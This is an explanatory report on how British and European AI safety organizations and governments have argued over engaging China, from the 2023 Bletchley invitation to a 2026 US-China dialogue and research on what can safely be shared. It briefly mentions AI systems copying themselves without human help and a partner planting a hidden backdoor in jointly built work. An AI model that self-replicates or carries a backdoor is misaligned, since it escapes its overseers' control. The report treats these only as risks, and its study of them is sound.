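# British and European AI safety organizations on engaging China

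## The organizations, and what engaging China can mean

AI safety is the work of keeping artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, either through misuse or because a system acts in ways its developers did not intend and cannot stop. For years it occupied mainly computer scientists and a few philosophers. Diplomats took it up around 2023, when governments began to worry about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. A government can regulate companies in its own territory, but a model that helps a terrorist design a pathogen is also dangerous to people outside the country where it was developed. The governments that signed the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on AI risk from a British summit in November 2023, called many of the risks "inherently international in nature".

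Nearly all the leading AI developers are American or Chinese. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to the American company Alphabet, and France's Mistral is much smaller than its American rivals. A European government that wants limits on the most powerful systems is therefore seeking to limit companies that other governments regulate. Concern about AI has also grown. On 30 November 2026 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that the development of AI might soon involve little or no human work, and the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out the international agreement he wants in response. Many European and American organizations disagree about whether China should take part in such agreements, and to what extent.

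### From a shared paper to a treaty

Engagement is any deliberate contact with Chinese institutions on AI safety. It ranges from two scientists writing a paper together to governments signing a treaty, and people who argue about it often have different kinds of contact in mind. It helps to divide engagement into five steps, each requiring more of governments than the one before.

Joint research is the least demanding way to engage China. No minister has to approve a joint paper, though researchers may have to check their partners against sanctions lists and avoid sharing anything covered by export controls. China has been the most frequent foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017, when it overtook Britain, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025). Americans still write most of their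 safety papers without a foreign co-author.

Another form of engagement is unofficial dialogue, which diplomats often call track 2, between experts or former officials who do not speak for their governments. The best-known example is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where senior Western and Chinese scientists meet to agree on joint statements. In one statement, described in *How the UK Should Engage China at AI’s Frontier* (Singer, 2024), the signatories asked governments to prepare together for AI emergencies, set up a framework for assuring the safety of models that reach certain levels of risk, and fund independent research into verification, meaning ways to check what developers claim about their own systems. The statement was not binding, but its signatories included Western and Chinese winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing.

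Inviting China to a summit engages its government. Britain did this for the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, and China signed the declaration alongside the United States. The host gives the invited government recognition and a say over the wording, and hopes it will sign. The resulting text is usually general. Bucknall and colleagues would class such a text as "coordination", in which the parties acknowledge a shared view or pursue a common goal separately. They reserve "collaboration" for work the parties do together.

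Membership of a technical network counts as collaboration in that sense. Several governments have set up institutes to test frontier AI, and in November 2024 ten members, including the United States, Britain and the European Union, launched an International Network of AI Safety Institutes. China was not a member. Its counterpart to these institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), appeared a few months later. Membership can involve joint tests of models, such as those the American and British institutes have run. Staff compare methods and results, and some of the methods concern chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

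A binding agreement would be the last step, and nobody has yet made one with China on AI safety. The nearest thing is an understanding from November 2024, when the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It has no treaty text or means of inspection. *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, by the campaigners Miotti, Amadori and Alfour, calls for an international ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more powerful than people. The Manchester Compact, which Burnham hopes to agree during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027, would fall between a summit declaration and a treaty. The government has announced four "guardrails" for it, including independent checks on developers and quick reporting of incidents, but has not given it a legal form. China is a member of the G20, so a compact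 among all its members would need China's consent.

Each of these steps involves more commitment than the last, but is not necessarily more dangerous. A treaty can oblige two countries to keep humans in charge of their weapons without either learning anything about the other's models, while a joint research project can pass on know-how. Someone can therefore support a high step and refuse a low one. Singer called the Bletchley invitation correct and wanted Britain to discuss emergency agreements with Beijing, but also warned that Britain should examine any technical exchange closely in case it improved China's AI.

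So two people can both favour engaging China on AI safety and still disagree about what form it should take. Suppose both are happy for a laboratory in Oxford to publish with one in Beijing. The first would also like retired officials from both countries to meet, but the second expects the Chinese participants to repeat their government's line. The second also wants the democracies to settle their own position before a Chinese minister attends a summit, and worries about what Chinese testers would learn from the network of institutes and whether anybody could verify a treaty.

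Most of the disagreement between European and American groups concerns the upper steps, called inclusion, which give China a seat in a summit, a network or an agreement. Two easily confused positions oppose inclusion. China hawks hold that AI policy should first secure a lead over China, and they distrust agreements with Beijing. People who put allies first hold that democracies should agree among themselves before they bring China in. Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) quotes the former British prime minister Liz Truss, who urged the government before Bletchley to withdraw China's invitation and work with allies rather than "those seeking to subvert freedom and democracy". This is a blunt version of the allies-first objection. Others who share it would gladly see China sign a treaty later, provided the democracies had drafted it, while a convinced hawk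 would probably not trust China to keep it.

### Britain

The British government acts on AI safety largely through AISI, its AI Security Institute in London. AISI tests frontier models, researches their risks and coordinates with other countries, according to the OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026). The government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* already gave it the task of laying foundations for "technically grounded international governance". Peter Kyle, then the science secretary, changed the name in early 2025, and the statement to the UK Parliament tied the change to national security. Taxpayers fund AISI. The latest Budget put another £500 million into a package that includes testing frontier AI, but the package also covers cyber defences and the protection of schools,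 hospitals and councils, so the figure doesn't show how large AISI's own budget is. Burnham has offered AISI's expertise to "other countries" without saying which.

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is a research institute that studies how governments and companies should manage advanced AI. According to GovAI's own history, Allan Dafoe founded it at Oxford in 2018, and it became an independent non-profit in 2021. It moved from Oxford to King's Cross in London in April 2025. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) puts its spending for the year at $11.9 million, almost double the 2024 figure, and lists its main funders as Coefficient Giving (the American grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy), the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy.

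The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, has a team that works only on China. The initiative's *China AI Governance* lists convening official and unofficial dialogues with Chinese participants among the team's aims. In March 2025, Open Philanthropy, an American funder that also funds another leading British institute, recommended a grant of about £4.25 million over four years for a technical programme at the initiative, according to Good Ventures' *University of Oxford — Oxford AI Governance Initiative*.

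The University of Cambridge has two centres in the field. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk works on threats to humanity as a whole. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, named after the British trust that funded its launch, studies AI's effects on society and houses a programme on AI risk and governance. Chatham House, in London, is an older and broader foreign policy institute funded by members, companies, governments and foundations. Its *How the UK should push for safer AI* (December 2026) argued that Britain could use its G20 presidency to lead on guardrails, but needed the support of both the United States and China.

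Two campaign groups also matter here. ControlAI lobbies lawmakers and campaigns in public against the development of superintelligence. ControlAI's *About Us* describes a British non-profit company and an American non-profit of the kind that may lobby freely, and names no funders. The lobby register of the German Bundestag (2026) gives a little more detail, including an address in Washington. The entry covers February to December 2025 and shows donations of between €110,001 and €120,000, almost all from one donor, Secure Future Research. That cannot be all the income of ControlAI's British and American bodies, but it is far below the $50 million a year that Miotti and colleagues estimate the campaign needs. PauseAI is a volunteer movement that demands a halt to the training of the most powerful systems. It began in the Netherlands in 2023 and has a British branch, so it is only partly British.

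### The continent

The Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), in Paris, does research and advocacy on the risks of advanced AI. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie of CeSIA co-wrote Bucknall and colleagues' 22-author paper. The Future Society began at Harvard and now works largely on European and international rules for AI. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), in Brussels, advises on fast-moving technologies. Its first funding came from the Dreamery Foundation, through which its Dutch co-founder Steven Schuurman gives, and from the Tanka Foundation. According to CFG's *Our funding*, those two cover its basic costs for five years, and other donors, including the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, pay for particular programmes. The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, in Geneva, works with diplomats at the United Nations.

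The Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS) in Berlin studies China in general, from industrial policy to the workings of the Communist Party, and AI safety is a small part of its work. The German foundation Stiftung Mercator set up the institute in 2013 and still supports it.

### Washington

The Washington organizations that lean hawkish are a varied group. The House of Representatives' Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party consists of elected politicians and is publicly funded. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD) is a research institute that treats Beijing as an adversary in most fields, including technology. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) are established defence and foreign-policy institutes. Their published donor lists include governments and arms manufacturers, and the researchers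 at each hold a fair range of views on China. Two others approach China through technology policy. The Institute for Progress (IFP) wants faster American innovation and has argued for strict controls on chip exports, and the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) is a think tank on the political right.

### Where the labels fail

Support for engaging China tends to be European and hawkishness American, but there are prominent exceptions. Singer, who defended Britain's invitation to China, works at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in Washington. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported that former American officials argued in July 2026 that AI safety talks would give Washington useful insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities.

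The Trump administration has itself taken some steps to engage China on AI safety. Before Xi Jinping's state visit in September 2026, the two governments were already discussing a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, even as they competed fiercely over the best models and Americans accused China of stealing AI technology, according to Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. During the visit they agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for incidents. The Chinese state agency's report, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), describes the two sides exchanging views on AI's "risks and benefits". The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The deal also covered faster work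 on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). In November the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, presented the dialogue as a way to protect both countries and prevent misunderstandings, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. These official talks commit the two governments to more than an unofficial dialogue does, but they exclude everyone else, including Britain and the European Union.

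Truss was not the only British politician to object to China's presence at Bletchley. Some of the institutes that appear British are also partly American. GovAI's London body is a subsidiary of an American one, according to GovAI's *Privacy Policy* of July 2026, and GovAI has been expanding in Washington, where it opened a fellowship in 2025. Its board in August 2025, as listed on its website, included Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, Toby Ord of Oxford, and Helen Toner of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank.

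The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes the wealth of the Estonian programmer Jaan Tallinn, has also funded organizations on both sides of the line. It gave $189,000 to the Foundation for American Innovation in 2023 and about $756,000 to GovAI in its 2025 round, according to Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI)*. Some of GovAI's 2025 fellows have since gone to work at the Foundation for American Innovation.

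## Britain's decision to invite China to Bletchley Park

In June 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced a British summit on AI safety. He at first said it would be open to "like-minded" countries, which seemed to rule China out. In July, The National's *Rishi Sunak urged to invite China to global AI regulation summit* (2023) reported a call to invite China. In August, the Labour MP Darren Jones wrote for the technology news site UKTN (2023) that China "ought to be" there, though he accepted that tension between Beijing and Washington would keep military AI off the agenda.

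At the end of August, James Cleverly became the first British foreign secretary to visit Beijing in five years, and said there that isolating China would be a mistake. A few weeks later, news broke that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher on suspicion of spying for China, which the researcher denied. Beijing was meanwhile pressing for a place at the summit. On 17 September, *Sunak government politicizing AI if it hosts summit without Beijing's full participation* (2023), an editorial in the state-run China Daily, blamed "anti-China forces" in London for spoiling the improvement in relations.

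Cleverly confirmed the invitation two days later, during the spy row. When reporters asked Downing Street whether China now counted as like-minded, Sunak's spokesman avoided saying yes, according to Hughes (2023), in *China invited to Sunak’s AI summit despite Westminster spy row*. He called China an authoritarian country that "represents a significant challenge", and said Britain should engage with it only when that served the British public. The government had not yet decided how much of the summit China would attend. Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, told the Financial Times it was still "working through" the details.

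Beijing's acceptance became public on the morning of 26 October, when Dowden confirmed it on BBC radio (LBC, *China has accepted UK invite to AI summit, says Dowden*, 2023). Later that day, in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) argued that any serious AI strategy had to involve "at least trying to engage" every leading AI country. That wording let him defend the invitation even if China stayed away, which he admitted it might. Chatham House thought Beijing was leaving itself room to withdraw at the last minute, since the United States had just tightened its export controls on AI chips.

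### Who argued for the invitation

Sunak was the most prominent defender of the invitation, and the people preparing the summit supported it. His two personal representatives for the event were Matt Clifford, a technology investor, and Jonathan Black, a civil servant on leave at Oxford. In *Matt Clifford*, a ChinaTalk interview from a few months after the summit, Clifford said the government decided "early on" that an international conversation about governing AI would not be credible without at least inviting China. He had made a similar case before the summit, according to PoliticsHome, calling for a "truly global conversation" that included countries with which Britain had "profound differences". But Clifford joined only about ten weeks before the summit opened, so his account does not establish whether Sunak was already thinking of including China in June.

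Clifford and others from the summit team travelled to Beijing to discuss China's part in the event, and found themselves "pushing on an open door". The Chinese government was keen for academics and companies to attend as well as officials. At the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute, the visitors saw a presentation on risk that covered AI systems that copy themselves without human help, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Clifford was surprised by how closely this matched Western lists of dangers. His interviewer, Jordan Schneider, was not surprised, and thought the Chinese discussion was "very much downstream" of the Western one. If so, the common vocabulary is evidence that Chinese researchers had followed the same debate, but weaker evidence that their government was worried. A little evidence of the government's view comes from a member of a British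 delegation, who recalled in ConservativeHome (2025) that the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, had said in Beijing that AI "could kill us all".

Cleverly and Dowden defended the decision in public, as did Michelle Donelan, the science secretary, and two of her junior ministers, Paul Scully and Jonathan Berry. Berry, also known as Viscount Camrose, was the minister for AI. Clifford recalled that including China was "not universally popular" in Britain or even in the prime minister's own party.

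### Sharing safety but not innovation

One of the government's two arguments for inviting China was that Britain could not protect its public from AI while excluding a leading AI nation. Cleverly made this argument in September, and Scully (2023), in *China*, repeated it in a written answer to Parliament, giving biological and cyber attacks as examples of the risks. Scully had been asked how inviting China might affect national security. He explained why the invitation was in the national interest but did not assess what China might gain from it.

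In UKTN's *Conservative AI boss on safety summit aims and risk of snubbing China* (2023), Camrose warned that leaving China out of the summit could produce a "bipolar world", with separate approaches to the risks of frontier AI. He told City A.M. in *UK minister* that having one method of ensuring safety for China and another for everybody else "would not be safe".

Camrose also claimed that countries can discuss safety without giving away technology. He said the summit was "absolutely not" about innovations in AI, which Britain would not want to share with anybody but its allies.

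The government's argument depended mostly on being able to share safety knowledge without also sharing capabilities. An opponent of the invitation could agree that Chinese AI might endanger people in Britain, and that Britain should therefore care what Chinese developers do, without agreeing that Chinese officials should attend a summit. If those officials learned there how to build more powerful systems, the British public might end up less safe than before.

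Camrose did not think anyone would "hold back" at the summit for fear of handing another country an advantage in safety, though he offered little argument for this. He was probably right about the sessions China attended, because they dealt with risks in general terms and Britain had already published its own papers on the subject.

The distinction is harder to maintain for model testing. Clifford told MPs the week after the summit that Britain's agreements with AI companies on access to their models were "hugely complex" because they involved commercial secrets, intellectual property and security (House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023). The companies had even agreed not to log what the testers typed, so that none of it could end up in a later model. This was plainly safety work, but the government, though willing to discuss AI risks with China,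 had no intention of sharing it.

### The case against

On the day of the speech, Sunak's predecessor, Liz Truss, sent him a letter opposing the invitation, and City A.M.'s *‘No reasonable person’ can expect China to play by AI rules* quoted it at length. Truss wrote that the Chinese state had used technology to oppress millions of people and saw AI as "a means of state control and a tool for national security". She added that no reasonable person expected China to keep to anything agreed at such a summit, given its "cavalier attitude to international law".

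Truss's most awkward point for the government was that the concerns behind its ban on Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, should also have guided the summit's guest list. In 2020 Dowden, then the digital secretary, had decided to remove Huawei's equipment from Britain's 5G networks, which Truss called the right decision. Chatham House attributed the ban to Huawei's close association with the Chinese government. If that association disqualified a supplier of network equipment, it is hard to see why a Chinese minister should help to discuss a technology whose dangers Sunak himself had compared in a speech to nuclear war. But Huawei's equipment would have stayed inside British networks for years, while a delegate at a two-day meeting hears only what others choose to say. The comparison is therefore strongest if Camrose was wrong about what a discussion of safety gives away.

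Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader, objected to inviting China at all, regardless of what it might learn. He said China was a threat and "engaging with them only makes us look weak", according to HuffPost UK. He also said the government's stance smelled of appeasement. On this view, the invitation alone harms Britain, because Beijing gains standing and gives nothing in return. The timing helped his argument. After the researcher's arrest, some Conservative MPs demanded that the government formally call China a "threat", and within days it invited China to the prime minister's flagship event.

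Even Conservatives who wanted a tougher policy on China disagreed about the invitation. Bob Seely, an MP on the foreign affairs committee, called it "broadly good news" (Forrest and Devlin, 2023, *Liz Truss ‘deeply disturbed’ by Sunak’s invitation to China*). He saw a risk that China would learn what everyone else was doing and then go its own way, but he did not want to shut it out before the conversation had begun.

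Ministers accepted much of what the critics said about China but did not agree that Britain should therefore have excluded it. Sunak said that inviting China "might not have been the easy thing to do" but was right. Cleverly and Scully both gave the best reply to the Huawei point, which was that Britain would protect its institutions and infrastructure, align with partners, and engage with China where this served the national interest. Under that policy, a government could consistently remove Huawei as a protective measure and invite China to the summit as a form of engagement. In the Commons on 9 November, a week after the summit, Donelan responded to the wider unease. She said that she did not dismiss the "very real concerns and grievances" of MPs, but that there could be no substantive conversation about AI without the country in second place. None of the MPs who questioned her that day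 attacked the invitation, according to the record in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023).

### What China joined

Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of science and technology, spoke at the opening session on 1 November, sharing the stage with Donelan and the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. Wu said China was willing to "enhance our dialogue and communication in AI safety with all sides", in the official translation that NDTV quoted. He called for a testing system based on levels of risk and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to RTHK's *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023). Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* (2023) reported that the Chinese delegation also wanted developing countries to have more say.

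Other parts of the speech fitted Camrose's distinction less well. Horsfall reports in *For global AI regulation to succeed, China must have a seat* that Wu called for countries to share AI knowledge and make the technology available to the public on open-source terms. Wu also said that all nations had the right to develop and use AI. Britain had invited China to talk only about safety, but Wu also used the occasion to ask for access to the technology.

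The second day caused confusion. Forrest and Devlin had reported beforehand that China would not be invited to it, and Wu did not appear in the official handshakes or the group photograph. But on 3 November his ministry announced that he had attended a ministerial meeting on the second day. Reuters (2023) reported in *China took part in leaders AI meeting* that the ministry would not say why China had failed to back that day's agreement on testing AI models. This made it sound as though China had refused to sign.

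Clifford told the MPs that there had been "no disagreement", because Britain had never meant to ask China to join the testing agreement. On the second day, Donelan chaired a track for ministers from all the countries present. China took part fully and supported the main result, a report on the state of the science led by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian winner of the Turing Award. Sunak chaired a separate track for a smaller group of governments and the leading AI companies, where the testing agreement was made. Clifford had helped to organize the summit and had an interest in presenting it as harmonious. But Dowden had said on the first day that it "might not be appropriate for China to join" some sessions of like-minded countries, which suggests that the exclusion was planned.

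Under the testing agreement, governments would make sure that frontier models were tested by outsiders before and after release, including for dangers to national security. They also planned to exchange staff and to share results where they could do so securely. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries and the European Union as participants. China was one of eighteen countries at the summit that were not in the group, along with India, Brazil and Switzerland.

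Clifford gave MPs two reasons for leaving China out of the group. The governments in it shared values and had long worked together on security. Chinese AI companies also did not serve customers abroad, while Western ones did not serve customers in China, so the two operated in "separate universes". Aaron Bell, a Conservative MP who thought the invitation sensible, pointed out that this could change. Clifford hoped that standards might converge, but thought China was unlikely ever to come under the same testing regime. Camrose had called a similar outcome unsafe, with one method for China and another for everyone else.

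Clifford later described the summit as having a "thin" global layer and a much thicker Western one. Britain had included China in a general statement but given its allies priority on testing.

### What the Declaration contains

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration on the first day. They recognized that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" if people misused them deliberately or failed to control them. They resolved to identify shared risks, build a common scientific understanding of them, and develop their own policies in response. They also promised to support an international research network on frontier AI safety and to meet again in 2024.

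*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, sets no limit on what anyone may build and does not provide for inspections or penalties. It twice allows for differences in "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". It does not mention military AI, surveillance or export controls, the subjects on which China and the West were most likely to disagree. According to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), participants discussed stronger measures, such as requiring developers to prove a model is safe before they release it, but left them for later summits.

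Sunak treated the signatures as an answer to the critics. He told reporters that some had said Britain should not invite China and others that it would never get an agreement, and added, "Both were wrong." Donelan told the Commons that China had also agreed to keep collaborating in the long term.

China's signature disproved any prediction that it would refuse to sign, but the Declaration could hardly test Truss's prediction that China would not abide by what it signed. Clifford told MPs that the Declaration was not a treaty and created no formal obligations, so China had very little to break. Greg Clark, the Conservative chair of the committee, welcomed the fact that the United States and China had said they would work together. Asked how, he replied, "That is the next step", according to PoliticsHome.

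Clifford claimed only that the text was "small, but it's important". He thought China had more reason to talk at the time because it felt well behind in AI. By early 2024 Chinese confidence had recovered, and he doubted that even this much would have been possible at a summit held that May.

### What Washington said

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo opened her speech at the summit by thanking Donelan and Sunak, and called it "inspiring" to see so many countries represented (*Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the AI Safety Summit 2023*). She then announced an American AI safety institute that would partner with the British one, Sandle and Holton reported for Reuters. On the same day, Vice-President Kamala Harris set out the Biden administration's own plans for AI in a speech at the American embassy in London. When a reporter asked beforehand whether the Americans might distract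 from the summit, Sunak's spokesman replied that it was right to work with them.

On 17 October, two weeks before Raimondo and Wu shared a stage, Raimondo's department announced further restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China. Bill Drexel of CNAS, the Washington defence institute, took Wu's remark about every nation's right to develop AI as a reference to those controls. Drexel told Henshall (2023), in *Why China’s Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*, that anyone who saw the two countries coming together at Bletchley would "miss the forest for the trees", since the United States had declared "something close to economic war" on China. He said American diplomats complained that China used even shared problems such as climate change and space debris as bargaining chips in its rivalry with the United States.

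Some American experts were less doubtful. Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University thought it "so important" that Britain had invited China, because China was one of the two main developers of frontier models. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed in 1968 to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, even though their relations were not good. Trager also saw "a lot of hope" in the American government that export restrictions would be enough to govern AI, but doubted that they would be.

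## British research institutes on what can safely be shared with China

In April 2025, Bucknall and colleagues, nearly half of whom work at Oxford, finished a paper on which kinds of AI safety research rival countries could do together at little risk. One co-author, Robert Trager, had doubted in 2023 that export restrictions would be enough to govern AI. The group examined a claim that Camrose had made before the Bletchley summit but hardly defended, that countries can discuss safety without giving away technology. By then, researchers at Cambridge had spent years on an earlier question, whether the West and China needed to treat AI as a race at all.

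### Whether talk of a race causes one

In 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030, and some Americans in technology and defence began to compare the contest to the space race. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, thought that talking about AI as a race was itself dangerous. Developers who believe they are in a race have a reason to cut corners on safety, and governments that believe it have more reason to fear each other. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh also looked for other descriptions of the rush to build powerful AI that might encourage countries to cooperate.

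The argument holds only if the talk changes what people do, and most of the evidence that it does comes from the United States. Transformer's May 2026 article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, based on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, describes the campaign against a Californian bill that would have made companies test powerful models before releasing them. A website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Pete Hegseth, the American defence secretary, went further when he ordered the armed forces to put AI into a range of military systems. Lawfare quotes him as saying that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (alignment is the match between what an AI system does and what people want from it). His statement supports Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument because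 it clearly accepts less safety for the sake of speed.

But a company that dislikes a safety bill would find another argument against it if it couldn't use China. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh accepted that the rhetoric partly reflected "real shifts in strategy", including China's ambitions. If the two countries compete because each fears the other's armed forces, changing the rhetoric will do little to stop them. There is also less evidence of the effect in China. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer about a meeting in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, just after the American government had published an AI plan that opened by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant complained that the plan made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is a single remark, though the participant was well placed to know.

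The argument also assumes that racing makes AI more dangerous. A China hawk can agree that a close race is dangerous and conclude that the United States should win by a wide margin, since a country far ahead can slow down and be careful. On this view, anything that helps China catch up increases the danger, and that could include joint safety research. Whether this is right depends on what the leading country would do with its lead, and Hegseth's remark does not suggest that he would use it to be more careful.

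In a 2025 article in The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, made the bolder claim that China is not in the race Americans describe. That race is to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match or outperform people at most cognitive tasks. They say that most of Beijing's influential policy advisers doubt AGI is close, and that China's leaders have not made it a national goal. The leaders want AI to spread through the economy and make China less reliant on cheap exports. Transformer adds that Beijing has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, as a state project to build AGI would require. Zhipu, one of the leading Chinese developers, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the idea of a race to decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" because it could be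 self-fulfilling.

The evidence about government policy is fairly good, but the policy could change. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and China promised to explore ways to develop it in the five-year plan published in March 2026. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that it would make little sense for Chinese companies to rely entirely on computing power when they have fewer advanced chips and less money. By her account, China's restraint is partly a result of this scarcity, which American export controls help cause. A China hawk could fairly take that as a reason to keep the controls.

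If China is not trying to build AGI, it gives up little by promising not to, and most of the burden of such a promise falls on American companies. Beijing should then be easier to persuade than Washington in negotiations, but Americans who already suspect that talk of safety is a way to slow them down would see this as confirmation.

Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* describes a collection of essays from the University of Cambridge's AI & Geopolitics Project. The contributors worry less about whether the picture of an arms race is accurate than about the risk that it will become self-fulfilling.

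### How much of the mistrust is misunderstanding

In July 2019 Ó hÉigeartaigh and others brought together scholars from Britain, China and Japan to discuss trust. Several participants had attended or knew of workshops on Chinese AI whose organizers had excluded Chinese researchers. The paper that followed, *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues, 2020), argued that mistrust between East and West comes more from misunderstanding, and less from real disagreement, than people suppose.

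They give several examples of Western misunderstandings of China. Researchers they cite describe the social credit system as a patchwork of schemes, in which banks and other financial institutions issue most of the scores, but Westerners often imagine a single score for each of 1.4 billion citizens. In 2019 the police ministry investigated 683 apps and banned 100 of them for breaking privacy rules, although people in the West tend to think that nobody in China cares about data privacy. The figures for Chinese public spending on AI research that circulated in Washington may also have been wrong by a factor of ten. Language makes these misunderstandings worse, because Chinese researchers usually read English and few Western ones read Chinese.

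Correcting these errors would be useful, but they mostly concern consumer privacy, fraud and budgets, and hawks worry about other things. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues acknowledged that deep disagreements would remain over the individual's relation to the state and over how closely civilian, private and military work should be linked. The link with the military matters most for anyone deciding what to share. If China's army can obtain whatever a university laboratory discovers, even perfect understanding between British and Chinese researchers does not help much. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues also listed the use of AI to track Uighurs, a Muslim minority in China, among the causes of mistrust, and better translation will not remove that cause.

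Their stronger argument is that people can agree on a rule without agreeing on the reasons for it. Buddhists and Western liberals disagree about the place of the individual in the universe, but many in both traditions support the same human rights. Washington and Beijing might likewise want a person to decide on any use of nuclear weapons, Washington out of respect for the laws of war and Beijing because the Communist Party does not like to delegate. Critics think rules made this way end up with too little content to be meaningful. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues replied that a rule is more robust when several traditions support it, which seems right as long as each side can see whether the other is keeping it. They also cited the treaty banning nuclear weapons as proof that countries with different values can agree, but this was less convincing because no country with nuclear weapons has joined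 it.

They also had to explain why powerful governments would listen to academics. They relied on the Cold War, when American and Soviet arms control experts came to share an understanding of the nuclear problem and helped their governments to cooperate. Noema's *The Bumpy Road Toward Global AI Governance* quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh on the Pugwash conferences, where American and Soviet scientists kept meeting "even when trust and cooperation at a government level seemed very far away". Their main example from AI is a 2018 protest by more than 4,000 Google employees against the company's work on a Pentagon project, after which Google did not renew the contract. This example is weaker because it involved staff in an open society putting pressure on their own employer, which is poor evidence that researchers could influence the Chinese government.

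### Why rivals have shared technology before

Bucknall and colleagues asked when a country gains by working with a rival. They based their answer on each side's interests and did not assume that China and the West trust each other. Ben Bucknall of Oxford wrote the paper jointly with Saad Siddiqui of the Safe AI Forum, which arranges contact between Western and Chinese experts. Their co-authors came from Cambridge, King's College London, GovAI, CeSIA in Paris, and North American institutions including RAND, Carnegie, Stanford and Mila, Yoshua Bengio's institute in Quebec. None of the 22 authors gave a Chinese affiliation, so the paper is a Western view of what would be safe.

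Rivals have worked together on dangers that neither could manage alone, as when the United States and China agreed to act jointly against money laundering through cryptocurrency. They have also worked together to share costs. The International Space Station is the usual example. ITER, an experimental fusion reactor, is a less successful one because it is nine years behind schedule.

A country that is ahead may even give away a safety technology. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of its permissive action links, locks that stop anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authority. Sharing the design benefited Americans because an accidental Soviet nuclear explosion could have started a war. The early locks were also simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

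Rivals have also cooperated to reduce the danger of a war that neither wants. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries let each other's unarmed aircraft photograph their territory. The observed country could inspect the aircraft first, and the sensors' resolution was fixed, so each side knew in advance how much the other would see. Bucknall and colleagues return to this example several times because it shows how to check on a rival without learning everything about it. It also shows how such arrangements can end, since the United States left the treaty in 2020 and Russia left a year later.

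### Four risks and four kinds of research

Bucknall and colleagues then listed the risks of rivals working together on AI safety. The work might make AI more capable everywhere, including in dangerous ways. It might help the country that is behind catch up. A joint project on cyber attacks might force a government to reveal the weak points of its power grid or other secrets unrelated to AI. A partner acting in bad faith might also plant a hidden flaw, known as a backdoor, in something the two sides built together.

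They rated four kinds of research against these risks: verification, which includes checking how much computing power went into training a model; protocols, which are written standards and procedures; infrastructure, which covers shared computers and software; and evaluations, which test what a model can do and how safely it behaves.

| Kind of research | Makes AI more capable everywhere | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives an opening for harm |
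|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
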